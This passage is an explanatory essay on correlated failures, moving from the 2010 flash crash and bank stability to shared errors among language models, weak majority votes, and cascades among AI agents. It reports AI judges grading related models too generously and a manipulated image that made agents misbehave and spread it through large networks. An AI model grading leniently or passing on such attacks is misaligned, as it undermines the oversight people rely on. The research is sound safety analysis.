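| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, sell about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price falls by 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders pass 27,000 contracts back and forth but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
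| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price steadies and recovers |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Some shares find almost no buyers or sellers and trade for as little as a cent or as much as $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices have returned to normal |

The fund's program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When the high-frequency programs began trading mostly with one another, volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours. Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from how the programs responded to one another.

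The crash in individual shares was partly of the other kind. Many firms had set their trading programs to pause when prices moved too far. The fall in the futures market triggered many of these pauses at about the same time, and some firms then withdrew altogether. Some dealers that normally filled customers' orders themselves sent them to the public exchanges instead, adding to the sell orders there when few buyers remained. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier level.

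The fund's sale was only one of the causes. Worries about European debt had already helped to cut the value of buy orders for E-Mini contracts by 55 percent between that morning and the start of the sale. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the official account. The feedback between volume and selling is still well supported, because it appears in the exchange's second-by-second records.

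### What ecology suggested for banks

In 2011, after the financial crisis, Robert May and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared banking with food webs and epidemics. May had earlier derived the stability criterion for random ecosystems. They argued that new financial products had appeared to reduce the risk to each bank, while hardly anyone considered the stability of the whole system. Their suggestions included dividing the system into modules to contain the failure of any one bank, and keeping banks from becoming too alike.

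Spreading risk can make a system more fragile. Suppose two banks each have 100 to invest in two independent assets. In a given year, each asset has an 8 percent chance of losing 60 and a 2 percent chance of losing everything. A bank fails if it loses 50 or more. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If each bank puts half its money in each asset, it fails only if one asset loses everything or both lose 60, and the chance of that is about 4.6 percent. Each bank is now safer, but the two always fail together, so the chance of losing both has more than quadrupled.

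If companies all adopt the most accurate AI model, each makes fewer mistakes, but they all make the same ones.

Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* reports two responses to the idea of basing financial policy on a simple ecological model. Physicist Neil Johnson objected that policies need rigorous statistical validation first, and compared relying on such a model to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. Economist Thomas Lux thought it essential to use what researchers knew about networks. Johnson's objection applies equally to AI, where nobody has measured the probability that one system's failure causes another's.

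### Why a vote among models may not help

Shared errors matter most when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three models each answer 10 percent of questions wrongly, and a system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent and any two wrong answers count as a wrong majority, the vote fails with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Suppose three models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and a majority vote decides the answer. If their errors are independent, the vote cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent. If the models always err on the same questions, the rate stays at 10 percent. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the rate is about 5.8 percent.

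Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and of 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 and 13 percent. That baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options seem more plausible than others, to people as well as to models. But plausibility alone can hardly explain why one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

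In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote couldn't identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and on two similar tasks. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

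k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This is another form of the formula for the meadow's insurance. With a φ of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
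|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Sentence inference, dataset 1 | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence inference, dataset 2 | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, since a user may not know beforehand which model is best. In Kohli's tests, a wrong answer was one that differed from the majority of 100 people, and people disagreed with one another on many items. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only about 7 percent of the panel's shortfall on the first dataset, so such items are unlikely to account for all of it.

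Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the result could be inflated by a few errors in the answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong for every model.

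The correlations differ on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that users should measure the correlation on their own task instead of assuming it from the models' names.

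### Do better models share more of their errors?

Kim and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

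This does not mean that better models fail together more often. If two models have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each have an error rate p of 30 percent and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.3, both err on 15.3 percent of questions. With p = 10 percent and ρ = 0.6, both err on 6.4 percent. However, the second model is right on 49 percent of the first model's errors in the weaker pair, compared with 36 percent in the stronger pair. A second opinion from another model therefore becomes less useful for finding the remaining mistakes as models improve and their errors become more correlated.

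Models may behave in linked ways partly because they train on each other's outputs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traces linked behaviour in different model families to shared training data, distillation and similar tuning methods. In the same audit, judges more strongly linked to the models they graded tended to grade them too generously. Goel and colleagues give an example in which a Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51 to 41 percent.

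### Cascades among AI systems

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI agents take over roles from people, and they expect many of those agents to run on a few similar models. These changes would make both kinds of joint failure more likely. Tests of single systems would miss such failures, because each agent can work as intended while the network does harm.

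In one experiment, errors spread as GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles eight times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, each time starting from the previous version. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about every article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent, a loss of roughly 6 percent of the remaining correct answers per step. Some answers were probably lost because the rewrites left out details, as a humorous version for teenagers may do, rather than because they stated something false. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models.

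Agents can also pass an attack to one another. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image made an agent misbehave and pass the image on. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for instance, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

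A plain mistake may also mislead the model that receives it. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can lead models to make mistakes even when the models were confident at first. A model's performance without those wrong answers was a poor predictor of its performance with them.

Errors could also spread through reference pages. If one model writes an encyclopedia entry with a wrong date and another cites the entry in an article, an editor may later add the article as a source for the entry. A reader who counts sources will then think the date has been independently confirmed, even though the article took it from the entry.

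An outage at a model provider would begin as a common-cause failure, because every service that relies on the provider's models would stop at once. It could then spread as customers switch to other providers. If three providers of equal size each run at 70 percent of capacity and one fails, splitting its customers evenly between the other two would push each to 105 percent, and they may fail as well. If all three had been running at 60 percent, the remaining two would rise only to 90 percent and could keep running. In 2010, dealers added to the pressure on the public exchanges in much the same way by sending their orders there.

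### What protection costs

A spare supplier therefore helps only if it is independent and has unused capacity, which somebody must pay for. Two providers that host the same open-weight model protect a customer against a data centre failure but not against a flaw in the model.

Dividing a network into modules limits how far a failure can spread. If agents work in separate groups of 20, a false figure can mislead at most 20 of them. But the division also keeps useful information from spreading, and Vu and colleagues' models gained most from text that others had written. If every group runs on the same model, modules offer no protection from a flaw in that model.

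Circuit breakers halt activity when something moves too far or too fast. In the 2010 crash, the five-second halt helped because it stopped everyone in the futures market together and gave buyers time to return, while the firms' separate pauses did harm because they removed buyers while sellers remained. Afterwards, the SEC worked with the exchanges on pauses that would stop all trading in a share whose price had moved too far. For AI agents, this suggests halting all messages or payments between them at a shared point, instead of having each agent withdraw when it detects trouble. A halt also interrupts legitimate work, and it helps only if someone can find the fault before activity resumes.

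Replacing one of two checking models with one from another family may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models by reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 on average) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent.

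The formula for joint errors shows why improving accuracy can matter more than reducing correlation. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent, with the correlation at 0.36, cuts it to 6.8 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no correct answers, which is to ask both models a question and its opposite separately, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both, they must share an error. This doubles the number of questions, and it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers. Finding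 the rest requires evidence from outside the models, such as running the code or having people check a sample of the answers the models agree on.

Hammond and colleagues also recommend releasing model updates gradually. If a provider gives a new version to 1 percent of its customers first, a fault that appears quickly will reach only those customers. But the other 99 percent must wait for any fixes in the update, and a fault that takes months to appear will have reached everyone by then.
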